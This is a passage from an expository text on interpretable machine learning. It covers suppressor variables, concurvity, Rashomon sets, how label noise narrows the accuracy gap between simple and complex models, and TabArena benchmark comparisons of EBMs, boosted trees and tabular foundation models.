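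The group lasso keeps or drops whole groups of features that the analyst defines in advance. To avoid arbitrary choices among highly correlated predictors, *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) uses both the group lasso and a variant that can also drop single features from the groups it keeps.

Stability selection leaves the lasso's penalty unchanged but repeats the fit on many random halves of the data. The analyst counts how often each feature gets a nonzero weight and keeps those that do so in, say, at least 60% of the runs. This removes most features that a single run would select by luck, but it can also remove useful features that are near-duplicates of each other. If every run selects exactly one of two income columns, and each column is selected in half of the runs, both score 50%, so the analyst drops both and loses all the information about income. To avoid this,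 she can also count how often at least one of the two is selected, which here is every time.

### A large weight on a feature unrelated to the outcome

Even when the best formula is unique and predicts perfectly, its weights can mislead. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warned brain researchers about this in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). They mention a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue, who needs to know where a mental function originates. The weights of a model that predicts well from brain signals may not show this.

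*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the simplest version of the problem. There are two features:

x1 = signal + disturbance
x2 = disturbance

Suppose the outcome is a signal, x1 is the signal plus a disturbance, and x2 is the disturbance alone. The signal and the disturbance are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The best formula is x1 − x2, which removes the disturbance and predicts the outcome exactly. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equal in size, although x2 is unrelated to the outcome. A model using only x2 has a mean squared error of 1, no better than always predicting 0. The best linear model using only x1 is ½x1, which has an error of 0.5. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor, meaning a feature that doesn't predict the outcome by itself but improves predictions by cancelling a disturbance in another feature.

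Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, describe a blood marker that indicates a disease but whose normal level differs between men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. If the marker runs 10 units higher in men, a good formula would subtract 10 for men. A doctor who read that line on a scorecard might think that men are at lower risk in general, when they are only at lower risk than women with the same marker level. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a model has to adjust blood pressure for age even though the disease is unrelated to age.

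Sparsity doesn't remove suppressors, because leaving them out makes the predictions worse. With λ = 0.3, the lasso gives x1 and x2 weights of 0.7 and −0.55. It drops x2 only when λ reaches 2/3, and by then the weight of x1 has shrunk to a third of its unpenalized value.

Importance scores have the same problem. Shuffling x2 raises the error of x1 − x2 from 0 to 2, and shuffling x1 raises it to 4. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) also finds that permutation importance assigns importance to suppressors. Wilming and colleagues trained linear classifiers on artificial images that contained suppressors. Most of the explanation methods they tried, including LIME, SHAP and permutation-based scores, failed to distinguish suppressors from informative pixels. But they counted a pixel as important only if it was associated with the outcome on its own,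 so a score that correctly reflected the model's use of a suppressor would be judged wrong.

Haufe and colleagues' remedy for linear models is to compute the covariance of each feature with the model's output. For x1 − x2, which equals the signal, the covariance is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. Researchers still use the method. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to models that predict behaviour from brain connectivity. The method suits someone looking for features associated with the outcome, but it would mislead a loan applicant. In the running example with f = X1, the covariance of X2 with the output is 0.9, even though the formula doesn't use X2.

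### Curves that trade against each other

Generalized additive models have a more flexible version of the problem, called concurvity. It occurs when some curve of one feature can be closely matched by a sum of curves of the others. The features may have no correlation at all. Suppose x1 is the difference between a patient's temperature and normal, spread symmetrically around zero, and x2 is the square of that difference. These three models make identical predictions:

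| Curve for x1 | Curve for x2 |
|---|---|
| x1² | 0 |
| 0 | x2 |
| 3x1² | −2x2 |

In the first model, x2 seems irrelevant. In the third, the curve for x2 slopes down, as if a larger deviation from normal lowered the risk. The usual centring of each curve at zero doesn't help, because it sets only the height of the curves.

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, tested this with neural additive models, which fit each curve with a small neural network. They simulated seven features, of which only features 1, 5 and 6 entered the formula for the outcome directly. Feature 5 was the square of feature 3 plus a little noise, so a curve for feature 3 could replace the curve for feature 5. The model with features 1, 5 and 6 had a typical test error of 0.528, and the model with feature 3 in place of feature 5 had 0.539. This gap is smaller than the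 standard deviation of 0.012 across five runs of the first model, so an analyst comparing single runs could easily have chosen the wrong set.

One proposed remedy penalises correlation between the fitted curves. Zhang and colleagues point out that if two features are identical, the penalised model uses only one of them, chosen arbitrarily. In another simulation, where two features interacted and had a correlation of 0.9, a stronger penalty made the curves less correlated, but they still depended on each other nonlinearly. Zhang and colleagues think the best compromise for now is to show experts several good models instead of one.

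Concurvity does not make every curve arbitrary. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) compared four ways of fitting additive models and found that they mostly produced the same curves, even though one built them from steps and others from smooth neural networks. It concludes that if two methods disagree where there are plenty of data, at least one has not converged. This check is useful when features are only loosely related, but when they are near-duplicates, both methods can converge and still disagree. Agreement doesn't rule out arbitrary curves either, because different methods may divide the credit between features in the same arbitrary way. An EBM, for instance, adjusts the curves in turn by small steps, so two identical columns get roughly equal shares.

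Sharing an effect between correlated features can undermine the repair that Caruana and colleagues proposed for their pneumonia model, which was to delete the misleading asthma term. Suppose the table has columns for asthma and asthma medication, nearly the same patients have both, and the EBM has split a misleading effect of −0.3 equally between them. Deleting the asthma term then removes only −0.15, so the doctor also has to notice and delete the medication term.

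### What a readable formula establishes

None of these problems makes the formula wrong about the model. Anyone who reads f = X1 can see that X2 has no effect on the output, without choosing between kinds of shuffling or relying on predictions for rows that never occur. The lasso's choice between two credit bureaus may be arbitrary, but once the lender uses the formula, the applicant can tell from it which record to check. A post-hoc score can also identify unused features correctly, but only if the analyst picks the right kind and the software computes it accurately. A sparse model's formula doesn't depend on either condition, and it also shows how the model uses each feature.

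If a sparse model predicts well on new rows, its features together carry enough information for that level of accuracy. Each of the ten housing lassos supports a claim of this kind about the variables it kept. None of them shows that an omitted variable is uninformative, and the suppressor example shows that a feature with a large weight may be unrelated to the outcome on its own. To assess a single feature, an analyst could look at its importance across all good models, as model class reliance does.

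A sparse model's formula doesn't establish any causal claim, and Rudin agrees. For example, she says that past crimes help to predict future crimes but don't cause them. (This is debatable, since a criminal record can make it harder to find work.) She argues that we don't have to use the same model to make predictions and to learn how the data arose. For the latter, she recommends methods that don't depend on any single model, such as the Rashomon importance distribution.

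Rudin prefers to estimate a feature's effect on one person by matching, which compares that person with others who are almost identical except for that feature. Anyone can inspect the matched group and judge whether the comparison is fair. If two features nearly always vary together, the analyst will find few good matches, which is a clearer warning than a coefficient of zero. But matching can't correct for what the records leave out. If the pneumonia records included only what doctors knew at admission, matched patients with asthma would still die less often than those without it, because the hospital treated them differently after admission.

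## Why a simple model can be as accurate as a complex one

Near-duplicate features can make a sparse model misleading about the world, but dropping one of them hardly affects its predictions. More generally, the accuracy lost by choosing a simple model can be close to zero, although Breiman thought readable models were usually less accurate. A complex class of models always contains one that fits the training data at least as well as the best model in a simpler class inside it. But in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) argue that if the complex class contains very many nearly optimal models, a simple model is probably among them, and that analysts can often guess this before searching for it.

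### From many good models to a simple one

The argument needs a measure of how far apart two models are. For yes-or-no predictions, one choice is the share of cases on which they disagree. It then runs as follows:

1. Take the Rashomon set of the complex class, with a tolerance of θ.
2. Suppose this set is large enough to contain a whole ball, meaning some model together with every model in the class within a distance δ of it.
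3. Suppose also that the simple class approximates the complex one closely, so that every good complex model has a simple model within δ.
4. Then the ball contains a simple model. Since the whole ball lies inside the Rashomon set, the simple model's error is within θ of the best.

If several balls fit into the set without overlapping, each contains a different simple model. A larger set therefore guarantees more of them.

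Semenova and colleagues also assume that the loss is smooth, meaning that a small change to a model changes its loss only slightly. Otherwise a simple model could be very close to a good one and still predict badly. The assumption holds when distance is measured by disagreement, because two models that disagree on 3% of cases can't differ by more than 3 percentage points in error. For example, suppose the best forest is wrong on 28% of the training rows and the tolerance is 3 points. Any small tree that agrees with the forest on at least 97% of the rows is wrong on at most 31%, so it belongs to the set.

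The simple model also has an advantage on new cases. A small class of models offers fewer chances to fit the training rows by luck, so training error is a better guide to test error. With 10,000 rows and 95% confidence, a standard bound that Semenova and colleagues use limits the gap between the two errors to about 3 percentage points for a class of a million models, compared with 11 points for a class of 10¹⁰⁰.

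### The Rashomon ratio and a rule of thumb

The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in a class that belong to the Rashomon set. For classes with infinitely many models, it compares volumes instead of counts. In the running example, the Rashomon set at a 5% tolerance contains the models (1 − t)X1 + tX2 with t between −0.5 and 0.5. If the class allows t from −5 to 5, the ratio is 10%. If it allows −50 to 50, the ratio is 1%, although the good models are the same. The ratio therefore depends on how many bad models the analyst includes in the class.

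Semenova and colleagues estimated the ratio on 38 public datasets by sampling decision trees of depth seven, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. They also ran five algorithms on each dataset: logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. On every dataset with a large ratio, all five had similar training accuracy, within about 5 points, and did about as well on test data.

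This led to a rule of thumb that only requires running several standard algorithms, since estimating the ratio is laborious. If algorithms of different kinds do about equally well on held-out data, a search for a simple model is likely to succeed. If the more complex ones do clearly better, a more complex class of models is worth considering. On a credit dataset from the scoring company FICO, for instance, Rudin and colleagues found that six of seven methods were between 72.0% and 73.8% accurate, and a tree with seven leaves reached about 72%.

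The experiment only partly supports this rule. It showed that algorithms perform similarly when the ratio is large, but using the rule means inferring a large ratio from similar performance, and on some datasets the algorithms did equally well even though the ratio was small. If logistic regression is one of the algorithms that did well, the analyst already has a fairly simple model and doesn't need theory to infer that one exists. The rule is more useful for guessing whether an even simpler model, such as a scorecard, would be good enough.

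Even the ratios that counted as large were only about 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ percent. Semenova and colleagues introduce their argument with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of complex models are good, a random sample of 459 has a 99% chance of including a good one. The ratios they measured are far too small for this reasoning to work. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, quote a count of about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ decision trees of depth four on 20 yes-or-no features. If those were random draws at a ratio of 10⁻³⁷ percent, the chance that even one was good would be about 1 in 10²⁰. The case for simple models therefore has to rest on step 3, the assumption that simple models are spread closely enough through the complex class, rather than on good models being common.

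### How noise shrinks the gap

Outcomes are noisy if cases with identical features can turn out differently. Suppose one rule is right 100% of the time and a simpler one 90% of the time. Now flip each label with probability 0.3. The first rule is right on the 70% of cases whose labels did not change. The second keeps 70% of its 90 points, which is 63, and gains 3 points from cases it used to get wrong, for a total of 66%. A gap of 10 points has shrunk to 4. In general, if the probability of a flip is ρ,

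error with noise = (1 − 2ρ) × error without noise + ρ

so noise multiplies every gap between two models by 1 − 2ρ, here 0.4.

The same formula shows how noise strengthens the argument about balls. With a tolerance of 5 points and no noise, a model may disagree with the perfect rule on at most 5% of cases. With 30% of labels flipped, it may disagree on up to 12.5%, so a cruder approximation is good enough. Noise also makes the gap between the two rules harder to detect. Without noise, 36 test rows are enough for the expected difference to reach two standard errors, while with noise it takes about 246.

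Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe how this affects an analyst's choices:

1. Noise makes the loss vary more from case to case. For a model with error rate e, the variance is e(1 − e), so for the simpler rule above it rises from 0.09 to 0.22.
2. Higher variance makes training error a less reliable guide to test error, and flexible models overfit more.
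3. The analyst sees this in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing, and switches to a simpler class.
4. A larger share of the models in the simpler class are good. Among them there may be even simpler ones that predict about as well.

Their experiments fit this account. When they added noise to real datasets, cross-validation chose shallower CART trees and smaller boosted models. Across 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as the model class became more complex, because the number of bad models grew faster than the number of good ones. On 12 datasets, they flipped up to 25% of the labels while keeping the model class fixed, and the number of good sparse trees generally rose. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental and that tight theoretical bounds are lacking.

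The second and third steps depend on how much data the analyst has. Noise hides a complicated pattern but doesn't remove it, so with enough rows a flexible model could still find it and gain the remaining 4 points. The argument is most convincing for tables of modest size. A lender with ten million past loans might still benefit from a complex model, even if individual borrowers are hard to predict.

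### Rudin's reply to Breiman

Breiman called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. He also coined the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many equally good models. In her 2025 essay, Rudin argues that simplicity and accuracy need not conflict when the Rashomon effect is large, because such problems generally have a simple model that is about as accurate as any other. Many of Breiman's own problems, such as predicting ozone levels, were noisy and should have had such models.

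Rudin thinks Breiman missed accurate simple models because he took "simple" to mean linear models and CART trees. A linear model has to change the score by the same amount for every year of age, whereas the risk of rearrest falls with age and then levels off. A generalized additive model can follow that curve and still fit on a sheet of paper. Computers in Breiman's time were also too slow to optimise trees fully.

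Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), wrote in a comment on Breiman's article that all his models with 27 to 36 features did equally well on test data. His scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman answered that Fair Isaac's method was an exception, but Rudin argues that it is the norm. Hoadley's result counts against Breiman's general claim, but one company's data can't show whether Breiman or Rudin is right about most problems.

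Rudin limits her claim that simple models can match complex ones to noisy problems. For example, whether someone is arrested again within two years depends partly on events after release, such as finding a job, and no model has that information in advance. She accepts that complex neural networks dominate nearly noise-free problems, such as recognising a chair, but writes that they have made no progress on many noisy ones "because they can't". The theory doesn't support so strong a claim, since noise shrinks the advantage of a better model without reducing it to zero.

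Tabular and image problems also differ in ways other than noise. Rudin and colleagues point out that nearly every method can classify the handwritten digits in MNIST, an image dataset with little noise, because the classes are far apart. Semenova and colleagues cite reports that between 8% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are wrong, but most of those reports concern image classification. Even when many photographs are mislabelled, a short list of rules about pixels is not enough to recognise a chair. Simple models probably do well on tables partly because the columns, such as the number of past offences, already summarise what matters.

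### Testing the premises

A large Rashomon set does not guarantee a simple model if the approximation assumption fails. Suppose a table has ten independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no, and the outcome is yes when an odd number of them are yes. More than 10⁸⁰ rules come within 5 percentage points of the best accuracy. Yet any rule that ignores even one feature is right only half the time, and a decision tree within those 5 points needs more than 900 leaves. If 30% of the labels were flipped, the tree would still need more than 750. Real tables rarely contain such patterns, but an analyst can't rule them out by counting good models.

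General results about approximation offer limited reassurance that a simple model can be accurate. Semenova and colleagues list one for smooth functions approximated by constant pieces, as in a decision tree. Its upper bound on the error is proportional to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of pieces and d is the number of features. With ten features, halving that bound takes 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as many pieces, and the model would no longer be simple.

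*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, 2024) proves that exactly one of three things happens when decision trees built from simple questions approximate a yes-or-no rule. Either (1) the trees cannot get arbitrarily close to the rule, (2) they can, but with no general limit on how complex they become as the required accuracy rises, or (3) some fixed depth is enough for any accuracy and any distribution of the data. The odd-number rule is an example of the third case, with a depth of ten, so even a fixed depth does not guarantee a readable tree.

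The number of good models is also a poor guide to how much they differ. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 neural networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. Varying the starting weights often produced fewer near-optimal networks, but their predictions disagreed more. Varying the order of the training data generally produced more near-optimal networks, which mostly agreed. A hundred nearly identical networks fit into a single ball, so they guarantee no more simple models than one network does. Semenova and colleagues suggest checking how often models from different algorithms disagree before concluding that the Rashomon set is large.

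The theory assumes that a tolerance has already been chosen, and 5 points can be a lot. In the pneumonia records, about 11% of patients died, so predicting that everyone survives is wrong 11% of the time. If the best model were wrong 8% of the time, a 5-point tolerance would include this useless rule in the Rashomon set. Even half a point means 5,000 more errors in a million predictions. Two models with similar accuracy can also give different predictions for many people. In the example with flipped labels, the two rules are only 4 points apart, but they give opposite predictions for one person in ten.

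An accurate simple model can still be hard to find. Computing the best decision tree is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. PRAXIS, an algorithm by Heile and colleagues, approximates the Rashomon set of sparse trees. The user sets a limit on the sum of a tree's errors and a penalty for each leaf. For each possible split, the algorithm quickly builds a good tree on each side and discards the split if the total exceeds the limit. In their tests, it regularly recovered almost all the good trees and was orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. But the quick construction can miss a better tree, so an empty result does not prove that no simple model exists.

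By default, the budget is also relative to a good tree that the algorithm finds at the start. PRAXIS could therefore return thousands of trees for a problem on which a forest is far more accurate. The analyst still has to compare the trees with the forest on held-out rows to find out whether the simpler models lose accuracy.

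## How much accuracy simple models give up

An analyst can measure how much accuracy a simple model gives up on one table by testing it and a black box on the same held-out rows. Benchmarks repeat that test on dozens of tables, and their results depend on the kind of outcome and on which simple model and black box are compared. For yes-or-no outcomes, an explainable boosting machine (EBM) is nearly as accurate as boosted trees, which were the standard black box for tables until recently. The gap is larger for numerical outcomes, and the newest tabular foundation models beat both by a wider margin.

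### Benchmarks of readable models

In 2021, Rudin and colleagues wrote that most algorithms tend to perform similarly on tabular data. Molnar and colleagues cite an older comparison by the statistician David Hand, in which simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones. The remaining gap can still be noticeable. Suppose that always predicting the most common outcome is wrong 30% of the time and a black box is wrong 10% of the time. A simple model that achieves 90% of the black box's improvement is wrong 12% of the time, so it makes a fifth more mistakes than the black box.

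Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven kinds of generalized additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. They tuned every model extensively, which took 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. This claim is modest because it could be true even if additive models matched the others on only a few datasets and were substantially less accurate on average. The result also covers only additive models, which are often much larger than a scorecard.

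Billa and colleagues tested a wider range of readable models: nine methods on 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and seven methods on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. They included no black boxes, so their results show how much accuracy varies among readable models, but not how much accuracy these models give up. For numerical outcomes, EBMs ranked first, followed by symbolic regression and two other methods that can fit curves. Linear models and decision trees were in the bottom group. For yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had a slight lead, and nearly all the other methods overlapped.

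Making a model of a given kind sparser reduced its accuracy very little. The lasso was about as accurate as ordinary linear regression while using fewer terms. GOSDT, the algorithm for optimal trees, was only slightly less accurate than a standard tree algorithm, and its trees were much smaller. Billa and colleagues limited the standard trees to six levels, though, so a larger tree might have done better. On numerical outcomes, replacing curves with straight lines reduced accuracy far more than dropping terms did.

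### How TabArena ranks models

TabArena is a public leaderboard that tests readable models and black boxes on the same datasets. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51. Those they removed included duplicates, datasets with artificial outcomes, datasets with leaks that nobody could undo, and datasets where a random split between training and test rows would be unrealistic. Only 13 of the 196 datasets in one earlier benchmark met their criteria.

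For each model that has settings to tune, TabArena tries the default settings and 200 random alternatives, and picks the best by cross-validation on the training rows. The EBM's developers supplied its range of settings, so poor tuning is unlikely to have put it at a disadvantage in the comparison.

The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Two models "play" each other on a split of a dataset, and the one with the lower test error wins. The ratings then give the chance that model A beats model B:

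1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1000 by definition.

Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the leaderboard as it stood in October 2026, with 99 entries. These are some of its ratings:

| Model | All 51 datasets | 38 with classes as outcomes | 13 with numerical outcomes |
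|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1957 | 1920 | 2395 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees), tuned | 1336 | 1340 | 1422 |
| EBM, tuned | 1220 | 1268 | 1105 |
| Random forest, tuned | 1138 | 1151 | 1130 |
| Linear or logistic regression, tuned | 949 | 1027 | 397 |

TabArena calculates each column separately, so ratings are comparable only within a column. Overall, XGBoost leads the EBM by 116 points, so it should win about two times out of three. When the outcome is a class, such as whether a borrower defaults, XGBoost should win 60% of the time, and the 95% intervals of the two ratings overlap. When the outcome is a number, it should win 86% of the time.

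On this benchmark the EBM, a readable model, ranks above the tuned random forest overall. Random forests were the black box Breiman used to argue that readable models are less accurate. But black boxes have improved too, and one of them, Kumo-Tabular, should beat the EBM about 99% of the time.

### From rankings to lost accuracy

An Elo rating measures how often a model wins, but not by how much. TabArena therefore also reports "improvability", the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the model's. Lower is better. Averaged over all 51 datasets, improvability is 4.4% for Kumo-Tabular, 18.1% for tuned XGBoost, 21.2% for the tuned EBM and 34.6% for tuned linear models.

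For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. Suppose the best method on some dataset has an AUC of 0.90, so its error is 0.10. On the datasets with classes as outcomes, the EBM's improvability is 22.7%. If that figure applied here, its error would be 0.10 / (1 − 0.227) = 0.129, and its AUC would be 0.871. The same calculation for the other models gives:

| Model | Improvability (classes) | Implied AUC if the best is 0.90 |
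|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 5.7% | 0.894 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 20.5% | 0.874 |
| EBM, tuned | 22.7% | 0.871 |
| Logistic regression, tuned | 33.1% | 0.850 |

The EBM's AUC is about 0.003 lower than XGBoost's and about 0.023 lower than that of the foundation model, Kumo-Tabular, while logistic regression's is about 0.044 lower. In 1,000 pairs of patients where one died and the other survived, the EBM would give the higher risk to the survivor in 129 pairs, XGBoost in 126 and Kumo-Tabular in 106.

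Simple models give up more accuracy when the outcome is numerical. If the best method's typical error in predicting a house price were $10,000, the errors corresponding to each method's average improvability would be about $10,100 for Kumo-Tabular, $11,300 for XGBoost, $12,000 for the EBM and $16,300 for linear regression.

These conversions are rough, because an average percentage may not apply to any particular table. Improvability also gives a lot of weight to problems that are nearly solved. Raising an AUC from 0.990 to 0.995 halves the error and counts as 50%, while raising it from 0.70 to 0.72 counts as only 7%, although the gain in AUC is four times as large. The improvability of a readable model is therefore probably well below its average on noisy tables. Some of the gap is also luck, since the method that scores best out of 99 on a dataset does so partly because it happened to suit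 the test rows.

### How readable the tested EBM is

The EBM on the leaderboard is harder to read than the single EBM that a hospital might print out. By default, TabArena splits the training rows into eight parts, trains eight models that each leave out one part, and averages their predictions. The entry called "tuned + ensembled" also averages over different settings, and it raises the EBM's rating from 1220 to 1254.

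For numerical outcomes, this averaging does limited harm to readability. The average of eight curves for age is one curve for age, so the combined model is still a sum of curves. But each of the eight models may include different pairs of features, so there may be many more heatmaps to read. For yes-or-no outcomes, an average of probabilities is no longer a sum of curves. If one EBM gives a patient a 10% risk and another gives her 50%, the average is 30%. Averaging their curves instead would average the log-odds, which gives 25%. A hospital could use the averaged curves as its model, but it would differ slightly from the model on the leaderboard.

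Nobody has entered a rule list, a scorecard or a single small tree in TabArena. The interpretable entries are mainly EBMs and linear models, and neither has to be sparse, so the benchmark can't settle Rudin's claim about very small models. An optimal tree with ten leaves might match the EBM on some of these datasets and do much worse on others.

### Newer models and harder tests

The top of the leaderboard changes quickly. On 16 November 2026, the leaderboard had 109 entries. According to Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a new version of the foundation model LimiX-2 then led with a rating of about 1998, followed by Kumo-Tabular at about 1971. Neuralk-AI's own model, Seldon, was fourth at 1904. Developers can test their models on the same 51 public tables while designing them, so some of these gains may not carry over to other data.

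TabArena also excludes some common difficulties, such as those that arise when a hospital trains a model on past patients and uses it on future ones or on patients from another hospital. BeyondArena, a related benchmark with 142 datasets, includes tables whose test rows come from a later period or from groups absent from the training rows. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) introduces another foundation model but reports that ordinary neural networks, tuned and ensembled, still did best on BeyondArena's grouped, temporal and large tables. On standard tables, however, foundation models have replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors.

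BeyondArena includes linear models but no EBM. For classification, the ratings imply that tuned logistic regression has a 27% chance of beating tuned XGBoost, compared with 14% on TabArena. This suggests that complex models have less of an advantage when test cases differ from training cases. However, the two collections also differ in other ways, such as table size and the amount of text, which may explain part of the gap.

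Very small samples seem to reduce the advantage too. Neuralk-AI reports results from TabBench-Bio, a benchmark of biomedical tables in which models learn from at most 100 rows with up to 10,000 features. The best entry, again Kumo-Tabular, was only 240 points above a default random forest, so it should beat the forest about 80% of the time. On TabArena it leads the same forest by 957 points and should beat it almost every time.

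### Foundation models with a readable last step

Some researchers try to keep most of a foundation model's accuracy while making the final calculation readable. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, present a method called TICL3. It starts from TabICLv2, a foundation model that turns each row into a list of numbers, called a representation, before it makes a prediction. TICL3 works as follows:

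1. Fit one linear formula to the foundation model's predictions for the whole training table, using an elastic net. All cases share this formula.
2. For a new case, find the training rows whose representations are most similar to its own.
3. On those rows, fit a second linear formula to the errors of the shared one, giving more weight to the most similar rows.
4. Add the two formulas together, and use the result to make the prediction.

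Like LIME, TICL3 produces a linear formula for each case, but it also uses that formula to make the prediction. If the formula gives income a contribution of 0.2, income actually added 0.2 to the score.

TICL3 was slightly less accurate than TabICLv2, trailing it by 1.1 percentage points over 386 tests on classification datasets. It beat CatBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, in 266 of those tests. However, TabICLv2 is no longer among the best foundation models. Its TabArena rating in October 2026 was 1561, almost 400 points below Kumo-Tabular's, so TICL3 is probably further behind the leading black box.

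The formula also leaves out part of how the model reaches its prediction. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a feature's contribution does not show how the feature influenced the choice of similar rows, or why the coefficients have the values they do. Both depend on the foundation model's representations, which nobody can interpret. Suppose the shared formula gives debt a weight of −0.30 and the correction for one applicant adds 0.10, for a total of −0.20. Reducing her debt by one unit would not necessarily raise her score by 0.20, because she might then have different neighbours and a different correction, so the whole formula could change. To find out her new score, she would have to run the model again, as she would with any black box.

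A lender that used TICL3 would also have a different formula for every applicant. A regulator could check the arithmetic of each decision but would have no short statement of the lender's overall policy. A variant of TICL3 fits formulas for a limited number of regions in advance and blends them for each case. This gives a regulator a fixed set of formulas to inspect, although the foundation model still determines how they are blended.

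KernelICL, as Eisenberg and colleagues describe it, instead uses a foundation model to weight the training rows for each new case, and has no formula for how the features matter. A doctor could see which past patients most influenced a prediction and judge whether they resemble the current patient, but she could not see which of their features made the model treat them as similar.

Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, start with an ordinary neural network instead. They rewrite its last hidden layer as a longer list of learned features, only some of which are active for any one case. The prediction is a weighted sum of these features. A separate program then looks for a short rule to describe each one. On six of seven datasets, XNNTab's accuracy score was either higher than XGBoost's or within 0.02 of it.

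The rules are themselves post-hoc explanations, although Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable. In census data, for example, the rule for one learned feature describes unmarried people aged 37 or under with relatively little education. It covers only 61% of the people who activate that feature strongly, and the network can respond to the other 39% for reasons the rule leaves out. An average prediction involves 29 active features on this dataset and 115 on the largest one, so even with accurate rules, there would be a lot to read for each decision.

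### Comparisons in medicine

For years, the standard reference on this question in medicine was *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models*, by Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019). It collected 282 comparisons from 71 studies. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, machine learning and logistic regression performed equally well on average. In the other 137, machine learning did better, by an average amount that would raise an AUC of 0.75 to 0.81.

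This is good evidence that flawed studies had exaggerated the benefits of complexity, but weaker evidence that there were none. Even for the better studies, the 95% interval included differences of about 0.03 in either direction at an AUC of 0.75. The review also predates tabular foundation models, and it grouped together quite different methods, from single trees to neural networks.

The pneumonia study by Caruana and colleagues is an early case where a readable model was more accurate than black-box models. An additive model that could fit curves and included pairs of features had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. For predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the additive model and boosted trees tied at about 0.783, while logistic regression, which is also readable but does not fit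 curves, reached only 0.752.

Differences this small are hard to measure. The pneumonia test set had 4,352 patients, of whom about 480 died. A standard formula gives a standard error of about 0.011 for an AUC of 0.85 in such a sample. When two models are tested on the same patients, sampling error tends to shift both AUCs in the same direction, so their difference is more precise than either AUC. If the AUCs have a correlation of 0.8 across samples, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02, and it could easily miss a true difference of 0.01. With 900 patients and 100 deaths, the detectable difference rises to about 0.044, nearly twice the loss from choosing an EBM over a foundation model in the calculation above. A finding of "no significant difference" in a study of that size is therefore very little evidence about whether the simple model is good enough.

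Weak baselines can distort a comparison in either direction. On TabArena, XGBoost with default settings is rated 1209, just below the tuned EBM at 1220, while tuned XGBoost is rated 1336, far above the default EBM at 1192. A researcher who tuned only one of the two models could therefore report either a near tie or a clear win for XGBoost. Comparisons between readable models can have the same problem. Billa and colleagues found that EBMs often outperformed a kind of additive neural network whose developers had reported the opposite. They attribute the disagreement to the developers' tests, which did not let the EBM use interactions between features.

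Leakage can create an accuracy gap between simple and complex models, or hide one. Suppose a table has one row for each hospital visit, and a random split puts some visits by the same patient in the training data and others in the test data. A random forest can match the patient's visits by an unusual combination of features and repeat her earlier outcome as its prediction. A five-line scorecard can't, so it will look worse by comparison than it should. If a column gives the outcome away directly, almost any model can use it, and all of them will look equally good. The heart-disease survey described earlier had the second problem.

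### The Fragile Families Challenge

Sometimes even the best algorithms can't do much better than a simple formula, because the recorded features contain too little information about the outcome. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a competition based on a long-running study of American families. Researchers received data on 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables collected between a child's birth and age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

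Many of the 160 teams that submitted predictions used complex machine-learning methods. The best submissions explained only about 20% of the variance on held-out families for school grades and material hardship, and about 5% for the other four outcomes. These submissions were only slightly better than a simple regression that the organisers had fitted with four features chosen by an expert.

The nearly 13,000 variables may not contain the information needed for accurate prediction, but the small number of families may also have limited accuracy. The teams could train on about half of the families, so they had roughly six variables per family. With so few rows, an algorithm has little chance of finding a complicated pattern, even if one exists. The teams also worked before tabular foundation models were available.

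An analyst can partly separate these explanations. If accuracy keeps rising as she trains on more of the rows, the sample size is limiting it. If accuracy has levelled off and very different algorithms all reach about the same level, the features are more likely the limit, and measuring something new will help more than changing the model. A simple model then gives up almost no accuracy, but both it and the black box may be too inaccurate to justify a serious decision.

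### Where simplicity is cheap

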